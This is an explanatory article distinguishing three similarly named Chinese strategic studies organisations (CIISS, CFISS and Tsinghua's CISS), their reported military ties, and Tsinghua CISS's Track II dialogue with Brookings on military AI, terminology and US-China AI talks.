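# Telling apart three Chinese strategic studies bodies: CIISS, CFISS and Tsinghua's CISS

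## The three names and what a Track II dialogue is

Three organisations in Beijing with similar English names take part in unofficial security talks with foreign experts. The China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS) is a membership society dating from 1979. The China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS) is a foundation dating from 1989. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a research centre at Tsinghua University. Outside scholars link CIISS and CFISS to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Tsinghua CISS has run a dialogue on artificial intelligence with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019.

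Accounts of such talks are often vague about the Chinese side. If a journalist writes only that "a Chinese strategic studies institute" met American experts on AI, this could mean any of the three, because writers use "institute" loosely for societies, foundations and university centres. A reader who guesses wrong may mistake a conversation with university researchers for contact with the Chinese military, or the reverse.

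| | CIISS | CFISS | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English name | China Institute for International Strategic Studies | China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies | Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University |
| Variants | "Chinese Institute for"; "China Institute of"; China International Strategic Society | Foundation for International Strategic Studies; China Foundation for International Strategic Studies; China International and Strategic Studies Foundation | Center for International Strategy and Security; Center for Strategy and Security; Center for Strategy and Security Studies |
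| Abbreviation | CIISS; rarely CISS | CFISS; FISS in older texts | CISS |
| Chinese name | 中国国际战略学会 | 中国国际战略研究基金会 | 清华大学战略与安全研究中心 |
| Pinyin | Zhongguo guoji zhanlüe xuehui | Zhongguo guoji zhanlüe yanjiu jijinhui | Qinghua daxue zhanlüe yu anquan yanjiu zhongxin |
| Literal translation | China International Strategy Society | China International Strategy Research Foundation | Tsinghua University Strategy and Security Research Centre |
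| Parent institution | None by its own account; outside scholars link it to the PLA | None by its own account; outside scholars link it to the PLA | Tsinghua University, through its School of Social Sciences |

### The Chinese names

The Chinese names are easier to tell apart because their last characters give the type of organisation. CIISS is a 学会 (xuehui), a learned society; CFISS is a 基金会 (jijinhui), a foundation; and Tsinghua's CISS is a 研究中心 (yanjiu zhongxin), a research centre. The ending matters most for CIISS and CFISS, since both names begin with the same six characters, 中国国际战略 ("China international strategy"). The Tsinghua centre's name is hard to confuse with either, because it begins with the university's name and does not contain 国际 ("international").

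Chinese-language sources confirm the names of the centre and the foundation. Tsinghua CISS's events page, *活动预告*, gives the centre's full name as 清华大学战略与安全研究中心, and a job advertisement posted there in June 2020 describes it as a university-level research body under the School of Social Sciences. The 2017 annual report from Peking University IISS (2018), another university institute with a similar name, lists Zhang Tuosheng among its council members as head of the academic committee of 中国国际战略研究基金会 (CFISS). The Chinese name of CIISS appears in On Think Tanks, an English-language directory whose compilers worked from the society's own website.

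### What happens in translation

English translations of Chinese names use "Institute" for at least two kinds of body, including societies (xuehui) and research institutes (yanjiusuo). *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, a 2002 survey by the China scholar David Shambaugh, has examples of both. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs is a xuehui, like CIISS, while the China Institute of International Studies was a yanjiusuo at the time. "Centre" is no more reliable. The survey's text calls the Centre for Peace and Development Studies a yanjiusuo on one page, and a footnote translates the same body's yanjiu zhongxin (research centre) as "Research Institute".

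An English name also tends to carry over into other languages. In *XI. Xiangshan Fórum*, Szenes and P. Szabó (2024) describe in Hungarian a security conference in Beijing to which CIISS had co-invited them. Although P. Szabó heads a university department of China studies, they call the society an *Intézet* (institute).

Translating the English names back into Chinese is even riskier. A word-for-word translation of "Institute for International Strategic Studies" gives something like 国际战略研究院, which is the name of the Peking University institute. Tsinghua CISS's English name, "Center for International Security and Strategy", becomes 国际安全与战略研究中心, which is the name of a centre at Renmin University of China. Peking University IISS's *年报* (2023), a later annual report, mentions both centres in its biography of Li Chen, who directs the Renmin centre and is also an invited expert at Tsinghua's 战略与安全研究中心.

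Tsinghua CISS has not settled on one English name either, though its abbreviation varies less. Its official profile uses "Center for International Security and Strategy". The *Overview of the International Forum on “Asia-Pacific Security”* (2019), on the same website, puts "Strategy" before "Security". A staff page uses "Center for Strategy and Security Studies", and a March 2026 notice among Tsinghua CISS's *Events* uses "Center for Strategy and Security (CISS)", which omits "International" but keeps the I in the abbreviation.

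The word "foundation" in CFISS's name is a correct translation, but it gives a poor idea of what the body does. Shambaugh calls the title unusual in China and adds that the foundation did not appear to give research grants; it sought money through contract research. He abbreviates it FISS and warns in a footnote against confusing it with CIISS. The "and" in the current English name has no counterpart in the Chinese, which may be why it is sometimes omitted. IGCU's *ZHANG Tuosheng*, a profile from a Peking University institute, gives his former employer as both the "China Foundation for International Strategic Studies" and the "China International and Strategic Studies Foundation".

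### "CISS" as a name for CIISS

"CISS" normally means the Tsinghua centre, but at least one writer uses it for CIISS. *When “Friendship” Becomes a Security Risk*, a January 2026 post on a personal blog, is about visits between Japanese and Chinese military officers, which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation and CIISS restarted in 2023. The blogger translates CIISS's Chinese name literally as "China International Strategic Society", shortens that to CISS, and lists CIISS as an alias.

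The post is weak evidence that others use "CISS" for CIISS. It is a polemic against the exchange programme that ends by treating returning Japanese officers as possible carriers of disease. Shambaugh, Szenes and P. Szabó all write CIISS. The society's entry on the *China* page of the Challenges Forum, an international partnership on peacekeeping, also uses CIISS and includes the society's own description of itself. "CISS" is best treated as a rare variant of CIISS, worth checking when it appears without "Tsinghua" in a text about military exchanges.

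The blogger also gives an earlier name, Beijing International Strategic Studies Society, used from October 1979 until October 1992. The Challenges Forum page has the same founding month but does not mention the name change.

### Other bodies with similar names

The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS, 中国国际问题研究院) belongs to the foreign ministry, and its acronym differs from CIISS by one letter. Shambaugh reports that the ministry had made it the key Chinese organ for Track II exchanges, so it is a serious candidate whenever an unnamed "Chinese institute" appears in one. It remains active, and *CIIS unveils annual diplomatic blue book* (Wang and Li, 2026) covers its yearly volume on foreign affairs. The ministry dropped its earlier name, "Institute of International Relations", to avoid confusion with the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations.

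The China Foundation for International Studies is easy to confuse with CFISS. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, says on its *Original Source* page that the foundation dates from 1999, works mainly as a think tank and is headed by Lan Lijun, a former ambassador. One of the translated essays that CSIS credits to the foundation is by Da Wei, the director of Tsinghua CISS, so the publisher's name does not reliably show where an author works. The Luxembourg Forum's *Pan Zhenqiang* profile lists Pan, a retired PLA major general, as vice-president of a "China Foundation for International Studies and Academic Changes" (presumably "Exchanges"), which may be a longer name for the same foundation.

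Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS, 北京大学国际战略研究院) belongs to the university's School of International Studies. The institute's *About IISS* page traces it to a Center of International and Strategic Studies that opened in May 2007 and became the institute in October 2013. That centre's initials are also CISS, which can confuse readers of documents from those years.

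Two other bodies share CIISS's English name without the word "China". The Central Party School had an Institute of International Strategic Studies, which Wang Jisi directed from 2001 to 2009, according to the World Economic Forum's *Wang Jisi* profile. A notice from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies mentions an Institute for International Strategic Studies among its departments (SIIS, 2018).

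### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort talks between countries by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial but include some serving officials.

In May 2024, American and Chinese government envoys met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI, which was Track I. The following week, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* described a Track II meeting held at about the same time, where experts from the two countries worked on standards for testing military AI. The Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that the Chinese military convenes in Beijing, is an example of Track 1.5. According to AMTI's *Notes from the Xiangshan Forum* (2014), it was a meeting for foreign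 scholars and the PLA held every two years until the organisers made it an annual Track 1.5 event in 2014. CIISS helped invite the two Hungarian scholars to the 2024 forum.

"Track II" describes a type of meeting, and one organisation can take part in several types. In June 2026 a delegation from Tsinghua CISS spent five days in Geneva. According to CISS (2026), it took part in both United Nations consultations on military AI and Track II dialogues.

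The term "unofficial" also needs some qualification in China. Shambaugh found no truly independent think tank on international relations there. With one possible exception, all worked within the hierarchy of a ministry, a Party department or the PLA. Their staff sometimes carried messages to foreigners that could not go through official channels, and the government used Track II meetings to float ideas and gauge reactions. His survey is more than twenty years old, so it may not describe how any one body works today. American participants keep up official contacts too. The team that went to Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand, and a former senior US official told DefenseScoop that good Track II talks depend on people who can brief their former colleagues afterwards.

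Even a participant's account can leave it unclear whether a session was Track II or Track 1.5. The same former official recalled an argument over acceptable error rates in which "a Chinese official" proposed a safety level of 75% and said, perhaps joking, that this would mean one dead American. If the Chinese official was still in office, the session was strictly Track 1.5.

Remarks like that one help explain why participants and their institutions often go unnamed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the point of Track II is candid discussion that governments might be unable to have officially. People speak less freely if their employer may read what they said. Shanahan and the former official asked the publication to hold its article until the meeting was over to "protect the process", and the former official spoke only anonymously.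 Both said they face criticism for taking part. The former official also assumed that somebody in every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans.

The resulting article names the country and describes the agenda and a tabletop exercise in which an algorithm's mistake kills a pilot. It does not name any Chinese institution or the convener (the organisation that set up the dialogue and invited the participants).

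A Track II participant may have more than one affiliation. Zhang Tuosheng worked at CFISS from 1992 to 2021, according to CISS's profile *ZHANG Tuosheng* (2020) on the Tsinghua site. He also sits on the academic committee of Tsinghua's CISS and has an advisory role at the Peking University institute. Because people attend Track II meetings as individuals, an organiser could correctly list him under any of these institutions.

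## CIISS and CFISS, the two bodies with military ties

When scholars link CIISS or CFISS to the PLA, they may mean that a military department supervises the body, that officers run or staff it, or that the military pays for its research. Most of the detailed evidence dates from around 2000, when American scholars traced both bodies to the Second Department of the PLA's General Staff Department, which was China's military intelligence service.

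The General Staff Department no longer exists. It was one of four general departments that ran the PLA under the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body through which the Party commands the armed forces. *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes how a reform moved many of these departments' functions to a much larger CMC staff. China announced the new staff's 15 departments, commissions and offices on 11 January 2016. The nearest successor to the old General Staff is the Joint Staff Department. Anything written before 2016 about a parent department is therefore out of date, even if the tie continued under a new name.

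### CIISS

CIISS calls itself a "national non-governmental academic organization". According to its own entry on the Challenges Forum page, which is undated but covers events up to 2014, a council heads the society and elects its chairman and vice-chairmen. CIISS advises government departments, the armed forces and companies, according to the same entry, and carries out research projects for them, aiming to "serve as their think tank". On Think Tanks listed the society as independent in April 2023, but it took that description from the society's own website.

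American scholars writing around 2000 described CIISS as a military institution. Shambaugh called it "entirely a military organ" affiliated with the Second Department. He left it out of his 2002 survey of civilian think tanks for that reason, and because a companion article covered it. That article, Gill and Mulvenon's *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions* (2002), describes a set of research bodies, some inside the PLA and some affiliated with it, that carry out intelligence work, exchanges and research. Gill and Mulvenon thought growing contact with PLA researchers gave foreign scholars a chance to test their theories, but also made it harder to judge how biased or reliable a new source was.

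Two other texts go further and call CIISS "subordinate" to the Second Department. One is the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment Institutions*, an undated appendix with references up to 1999. The other is *China's Research Institutes*, which the defence analyst Michael Pillsbury prepared in October 2001 for the US-China Commission, a body that reports to the US Congress. The two share much of their wording, so they are best treated as a single account. Both support the claim with facts about who chaired CIISS and who worked there, but neither cites a document showing that the Second Department supervised it.

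CIISS's description of itself may be compatible with the outside accounts. Shambaugh writes that every Chinese think tank needs a sponsoring organisation (guakao danwei), whatever it claims about its independence. A society could therefore be legally "non-governmental" and still have a military sponsor. CIISS does not name its sponsor in the Challenges Forum entry.

The chairmanship is better evidence of a tie, because readers can compare it with officers' careers.

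| Chairman | When in the chair | PLA post at the time | Source for the chairmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong Guangkai | October 2001 | Deputy chief of the General Staff, for intelligence | US-China Commission |
| Qi Jianguo | Until 2013 | Deputy chief of the General Staff | *When “Friendship” Becomes a Security Risk* |
| Sun Jianguo | January 2014 and January 2015 | Deputy chief of the General Staff | *When “Friendship” Becomes a Security Risk* |
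| Chen Guangjun | 2021 to 2023 | Not stated | On Think Tanks |
| Jing Jianfeng | January 2026 | Deputy chief of the Joint Staff Department | *When “Friendship” Becomes a Security Risk* |

Other sources support parts of this list. The author biography of Xiong in *国际关系与国家安全 (English Edition)* gives both his General Staff post and his CIISS chairmanship. CNA, an American research organisation, translated an article by Qi (2013) and noted in the foreword that he had become deputy chief for foreign relations and intelligence in December 2012. Xiong and Qi therefore both oversaw intelligence for the General Staff. However, the two jobs were not always held together, as Sun remained CIISS chairman until 2018, about a year after he stopped being a deputy chief.

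The entry for Jing matters most for the present but has the weakest support. Only the blogger names him as CIISS's head, and the same post gets at least one title wrong, listing Sun as a vice chief of the Joint Staff Department in January 2014, two years before that department existed. An online encyclopedia entry, *Jing Jianfeng*, does confirm that Jing, an air force lieutenant general, has been a deputy chief of the Joint Staff Department since December 2021. If he also chairs CIISS, the old practice of giving the chair to a serving deputy chief has survived the reorganisation. The claim needs a better source, such as a CIISS announcement or a report in the Chinese press.

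None of the accounts written after January 2016 names the department that now supervises CIISS. A reasonable guess is that the society moved to the Joint Staff Department along with other General Staff work.

In 2001 the US-China Commission report described CIISS's people as civilians and retired military attachés (officers who had served in Chinese embassies). Foreigners could not visit the General Staff Department, so the report recommended CIISS as a "window" on what military intelligence was thinking. Yang Jun fits the report's description of the staff. According to *Senior Colonel Yang Jun (Retd)*, a 2022 speaker's biography published by the Pakistani think tank CASS for one of its conferences, he spent more than 33 years in the PLA and was defence attaché in Lebanon before he became a senior research fellow at CIISS. An undated conference biography from the Asan Institute in Seoul describes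 a senior colonel at the PLA's Academy of Military Science who also advises CIISS. His main job is at the academy, so the biography is evidence of a personal link but not much evidence of who controls CIISS.

Menegazzi (2015), in *Chinese Military Think Tanks*, a survey for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, includes both CIISS and CFISS among the most prominent military think tanks. She argues that most of the experts with military ranks whom foreigners meet are academics employed by the military, and that many have never been on active duty. None of her three examples comes from CIISS or CFISS, and Yang, who has held command posts, does not fit the pattern. Her abbreviations also need careful reading, since she places a former navy officer at the foreign ministry's "CISS" when she means CIIS.

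Menegazzi expected conversations with these bodies to become less useful, because she thought government plans from 2014 would leave PLA academics less room to speak independently abroad. The plans required all think tanks, including military ones, to work out by 2020 how they would adopt "Chinese characteristics", which included following the correct political line. CIISS's meetings already had a strong political element. In January 2015, according to the blogger, Sun told more than 180 officials, officers and experts at the annual meeting to carry out the Party leadership's decisions on national security.

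CIISS publishes a quarterly journal, *International Strategic Studies* (国际战略研究, Guoji zhanlüe yanjiu), which appeared in both Chinese and English when Pillsbury described it. He thought it deserved attention because the chief of the Second Department, who oversaw CIISS, represented the PLA in foreign policy discussions below the Politburo. The journal's articles might therefore reflect more than an intelligence assessment.

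The journal was still appearing at the end of 2024, when a library in Bangladesh catalogued two issues. In the September issue, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) wrote on subjects including Ukraine's foreign policy and US-India cooperation on military technology. The December issue had articles by Su, Cao and Shi (2024) on American military aid to Israel and on United Nations peacekeeping. The library received the December issue through a publication exchange, a routine form of contact between institutes.

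CIISS's recorded contacts abroad cover several countries, and the Chinese military is often directly involved:

- **Peacekeeping:** In 2004 CIISS and the defence ministry's peacekeeping office hosted China's first high-level seminar on peacekeeping, as part of the Challenges Forum. The forum's annual meeting in 2014 took place at the ministry's own peacekeeping centre.
- **India:** On 19 December 2012 a five-member CIISS delegation visited the Vivekananda International Foundation (VIF), a think tank in New Delhi. They discussed China's change of leadership, a month after Xi Jinping became head of the Party, and the full range of relations between the two countries. The hosts' notice, VIF's *Interaction with CIISS on Political Change Over in China*, describes the visitors' institute as having a "strong military background".
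- **Japan:** The exchange of officers with Japan dates from 2001. The Nippon Foundation's *China’s PLA Delegation Visits Japan for First Time in 5 Years* (2024) reports that 20 PLA officers visited in May 2024. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation budgeted 19 million yen for the programme in fiscal 2025, the third year of a five-year plan. The claim that CIISS is the Chinese partner comes from the blogger.

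The VIF notice is useful because VIF was the host and had no evident reason to exaggerate, but "background" could mean supervision, staff or reputation. The peacekeeping events, which CIISS itself reports, are firmer evidence of a working relationship with the defence ministry.

### CFISS

CFISS dates from June 1989. Shambaugh cites a September 1989 brochure in which the foundation called itself independent and non-profit. It also claimed approval from the People's Bank of China, the central bank, and registration with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. The US-China Commission's 2001 report puts the founding in "the last few years", which must be wrong if Shambaugh has the brochure's date right.

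Shambaugh did not accept the claim of independence, writing in 2002 that the foundation had had strong ties to the Second Department from the start. His most specific evidence was its staff, many of whom were colonels or senior colonels on active duty, although the foundation had also put retired diplomats and civilians on its advisory council. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, officers who had retired or were on leave set up the foundation. Pillsbury's 2001 version adds English-speaking diplomats to the founders. Serving officers would be the stronger sign of military control, because they remain under orders.

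CFISS did contract research for both the PLA and the foreign ministry, and it also looked for private clients. Pillsbury adds that it had permission to engage in business. Neither he nor Shambaugh gives figures, so it is impossible to tell how much of its income came from the military.

The two also disagree about publications. Pillsbury credits the foundation with a journal and a few books a year, while Shambaugh found occasional monographs and no journal. Pillsbury names one of the books, *Can Taiwan Become Independent?* (1995), which warned of a major danger in Taiwan's movement towards independence. Other publishers had turned it down as too controversial. Pillsbury believed the foundation could take such risks because it was close to both the foreign ministry and military intelligence.

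Despite the foundation's good connections, Shambaugh judged its influence on policy "marginal" in 2002. He also reported that, after a promising start, it had not been very active in international exchanges in recent years. One exception was its role as the Chinese counterpart of the Preventive Defense Initiative, a project of Stanford and Harvard. His judgement is more than two decades old, and the part about exchanges is certainly out of date.

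Evidence of a military tie is thin after that. Menegazzi still counted the foundation as a military think tank in 2015, but did not explain why or name a parent body. The foundation has also employed at least one former officer. An undated Tsinghua CISS profile lists Zhang Tuosheng as director of the foundation's Center for Foreign Policy Studies and a former deputy defence attaché in London. None of the accounts from after the reorganisation names the foundation's current head or supervising body, or reports whether serving officers still work there.

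### The Strategic Security Dialogue

CFISS's best-documented recent activity is the annual U.S.-China Track II Strategic Security Dialogue, which it convenes with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York. The two bodies held the 15th dialogue in Guizhou, a province in south-west China, from 20 to 22 October 2025.

Experts and former officials from both countries held the talks off the record. Their main aim was to establish long-term principles and mechanisms for managing competition, preventing crises and finding areas where the two governments could coordinate. The sessions covered Taiwan, the South China Sea, cybersecurity, maritime security, and relations between the two countries and between their militaries.

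AI is not on that list. The National Committee's notice is only a short summary, so AI may have come up under cybersecurity or military relations, but the notice is not evidence that this was an AI dialogue. It also does not name the individual participants, so it does not show whether serving or retired PLA officers sat on the Chinese side.

After the dialogue, the American participants went to Beijing for meetings with Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy head of the Party's International Department and representatives of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. They also met the American ambassador. The meeting with the Academy does not show that CFISS belongs to the PLA, since the foreign ministry and the Party received the visitors too.

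### How the two bodies differ

Shambaugh, who separates the two most clearly, thought CIISS belonged wholly to the military but included CFISS in a survey of civilian think tanks despite its serving colonels. Pillsbury's report for the US-China Commission lists both as PLA-affiliated institutes, but describes CFISS as close to the foreign ministry as well as to military intelligence. In both accounts CFISS, unlike CIISS, had a mix of patrons.

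The leadership evidence supports the same conclusion. Several senior officers have chaired CIISS while serving as deputy chiefs of the PLA's top staff body, and there is no similar record for CFISS. CIISS also has a journal that was still in print in late 2024. Its foreign contacts include events it runs jointly with the defence ministry, while CFISS's main documented partner is an American non-profit that brings together former officials and experts.

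The relationship between the two is less clear. If both had ties to the Second Department, one intelligence service had two bodies for meeting foreigners. Neither Shambaugh nor Pillsbury explains how CIISS and CFISS divided the work, and the present supervisors of both bodies are also unknown. CIISS's retired officers, and possibly its chairman, are signs of a continuing military tie. The evidence that CFISS is a military body today comes mainly from descriptions dating from 2015 and earlier, so a writer who repeats them should give the date.

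## Tsinghua's CISS and its AI dialogue with Brookings

Tsinghua CISS is decades younger than CIISS and CFISS. It was founded on 7 November 2018, according to a profile in its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), a report on its talks with European experts. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was the founding chair. The director is now Da Wei, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, and his deputies are Chen Qi, Liu Feng and Xiao Qian. Xiao, who appears most often in accounts of the AI talks, is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

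### A university centre that works for the state

Tsinghua CISS describes its purpose as serving "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and it carries out research for government ministries, including those for foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. It is therefore not independent of the state, though readers used to Western universities may assume that a university centre would be.

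The Communist Party is directly involved in running the centre. Xiang Botao, who heads its management committee, is deputy secretary of Tsinghua University's Party committee, and the Party committee is the highest authority in a Chinese public university. The management committee's other members are the Party secretary of the School of Social Sciences and people from the university's research administration and education foundation.

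Tsinghua's CISS has much weaker military links than CIISS. Its staff page lists Yao Yunzhu, an adviser at the China Association of Military Science, among its senior scholars, but the centre's leaders are Tsinghua academics.

### How the Brookings dialogue began

At a public webinar in January 2025, Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while he worked at Brookings, recalled that around 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race (transcript in Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). The computer program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and AI seemed to be improving very quickly. Meserole feared that each country would build up its military AI in response to the other, with no channel for explaining its intentions, and that this could end in a conflict neither wanted. He favoured starting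 with two countries because he thought norms on nuclear weapons had also begun between two countries before spreading to others.

According to Xiao, her centre held a session on AI governance in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts. Afterwards someone from Brookings asked the centre's chair, whom Xiao described as a former vice foreign minister (evidently Fu), about a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October.

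Two private organisations outside China funded the dialogue. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from April 2024, names them as the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest. Forrest told the webinar that the idea behind Minderoo's funding was "no harm to citizens", meaning that military AI should spare civilians. Foreign funding does not make the Chinese team independent of its government, but it means that the dialogue's existence is not evidence of Chinese state funding.

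### Fourteen rounds

The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds. By then, Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense for policy, had led the American team for about two years. He announced that the next round would be in February, alongside the Munich Security Conference.

The 13th round took place in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, with more than 30 participants, including Kahl and Da, according to Tsinghua CISS (2025). The 14th took place in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with over 40 participants, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026).

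The dialogue had still held only 14 rounds on 18 August 2026, when the centre posted a summary of its report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). That summer, Xiao and R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, had also described the talks on a panel at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva, but the panel was not a 15th round.

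The two hosts use slightly different names for the dialogue. Kahl called it a dialogue on AI and "national security", while the Tsinghua notices use "international security", so someone compiling a list of US-China talks could easily count it twice.

### One term, two definitions

Early in the talks, the participants found they had no shared definitions of basic terms. An American and a Chinese expert could both support limits on "autonomous weapons" while having different machines in mind. The teams therefore decided to compile glossaries, and at the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms.

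They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had already published instead of negotiating a single definition for each term, which might have been too vague to be useful. The first results appeared on both organisations' websites in August 2024. By June 2026 each side had issued three reports on terminology, according to a Chinese-language report from Tsinghua CISS.

The entry on autonomous weapons in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) shows why this matters. It relies on a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which divides such weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

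- it carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes at any point in the mission;
- nobody can stop it after activation;
- it kills regardless of conditions or targets;
- it learns and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted.

China proposes to prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but humans must be able to intervene at any time.

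The Pentagon's definition is much broader. Directive 3000.09, the policy in force when the glossaries came out, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override.

By the Pentagon's definition, a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if an operator can call it back. It is not one of the weapons China calls unacceptable, because somebody can still stop it. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" without settling the definition, the American side might think the ban covered this drone and the Chinese side might not.

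Some English terms have no exact Chinese equivalent. For "chain of command", the Chinese team offers "command relationship" as the nearest concept. The team notes that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about military AI, is not an official military term, and interprets it to mean that a human confirms critical steps such as verifying the target and launching the strike.

Many of the glossary's entries come from government standards, military reference works or a 2011 PLA dictionary, but the team compiled its definition of "intelligent weapons" from two decades of writing by Chinese scholars. The glossary is therefore not a complete guide to official Chinese policy, and it is worth checking an entry's footnote before quoting it as China's position.

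### Risk tiers and loss of control

Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, joined the terminology group in September 2023. She told the webinar that everybody agreed AI risks needed to be managed, but the discussion kept returning to what exactly those risks were. Some of the dangers people raised were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse, and she wanted to know which were new.

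The Dubai round focused on a "risk-tiering framework", which generally means sorting risks by how serious they are, so that the gravest get the strictest safeguards. The experts worked through specific scenarios and discussed what measures each would need. They also compared their understanding of "loss of control", a term for cases when humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Two exercises dealt with threats from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and with AI systems that behave inconsistently.

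Tsinghua CISS's short notice does not give the number of tiers, the criteria for placing a risk in one, or any agreed text. The framework was probably unfinished, since the Munich round three months later covered risk tiers, loss of control and non-state actors again. That meeting also covered nuclear and biological security, and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as a way to prevent loss of control.

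### Do the talks achieve anything?

By April 2024 the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that such weapons should have appropriate human oversight and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The nuclear principle is the part of the dialogue most likely to have affected policy. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima in November 2024, seven months after Brookings published the experts' view. Kahl spoke proudly of this at the webinar, and Forrest went further, tracing the presidents' agreement back to the glossary. Neither explained how the experts' idea reached the presidents. The United States had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, so the American side did not need a Track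 II dialogue to think of it. The talks may have helped on the Chinese side, but the timing alone is not enough to show that.

Xiao thought the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. But she said tension between the two countries had limited its progress, and that distrust and competition over technology had made it harder to establish confidence-building measures (practical steps that reassure each side about the other's intentions).

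Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said he had heard people inside and outside government doubt that Track II talks are worth having at all. He raised this with Edelman in a Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva, *From Geneva* (2026).

Edelman accepted that people outside government cannot make policy, but argued that this is part of what makes them useful, because they can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials also lack the time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every issue, so they depend on outside experts for some of their ideas. He said Track II may supply better ideas than official talks, but did not claim that it gives better access.

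This account of how such talks could help is reasonable, but it comes from a participant and does not show that they have helped. The deniability he values also makes success hard to prove, since a government can borrow an idea without acknowledging its source. Hass added that progress had been uneven over the seven years, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. A single unproductive round is therefore weak evidence against the dialogue, though the same reasoning could be used to excuse a long run of them.

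### The official AI talks

The Brookings dialogue is separate from the governments' talks, although its organisers hoped to prepare the way for them. Hass called the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. More than two years passed without another official meeting.

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, which has since begun. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States. "First" must mean first under the trade mechanism, given the meeting in 2024.

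Two days later *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two countries had agreed during Xi's state visit to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. It said the "next round" of the dialogue would be in November, which suggests that Beijing counted the September session as a first round. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

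The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents at the dialogue's November round in Shenzhen. After the presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, an agreement between the presidents does not by itself confirm that the November round of the dialogue took place.

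Members of the Tsinghua team have tried to influence the official agenda. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposed that the two governments start with misuse by non-state actors, which she thought offered the best chance of early cooperation. She also suggested a technical working group on AI malfunctions and designated emergency contact points that could later grow into a formal crisis channel. She wanted experts involved because of an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to act in a crisis.

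The incident channel the governments agreed on later that month resembles her proposal. But the essay had been on the centre's website for only about three weeks by then, so officials may well have been working on the idea already.

The essay also gives some idea of how freely the centre's staff can write. Xiao criticised Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and more mildly criticised Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda. The essay first appeared in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. Tsinghua CISS then published it with a Chinese translation, so Chinese readers could also read the criticism of Beijing.

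### The centre's other AI talks

Tsinghua CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict-mediation organisation in Geneva, held four rounds of talks on AI and international security between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, a military AI system misidentified civilian ships, and the participants discussed how the error could escalate into a wider confrontation. The hosts' summary recommends inviting defence and foreign policy institutions to send observers, which could move the talks from Track II towards Track 1.5. The centre has since announced a fifth round of its China-Europe dialogue.

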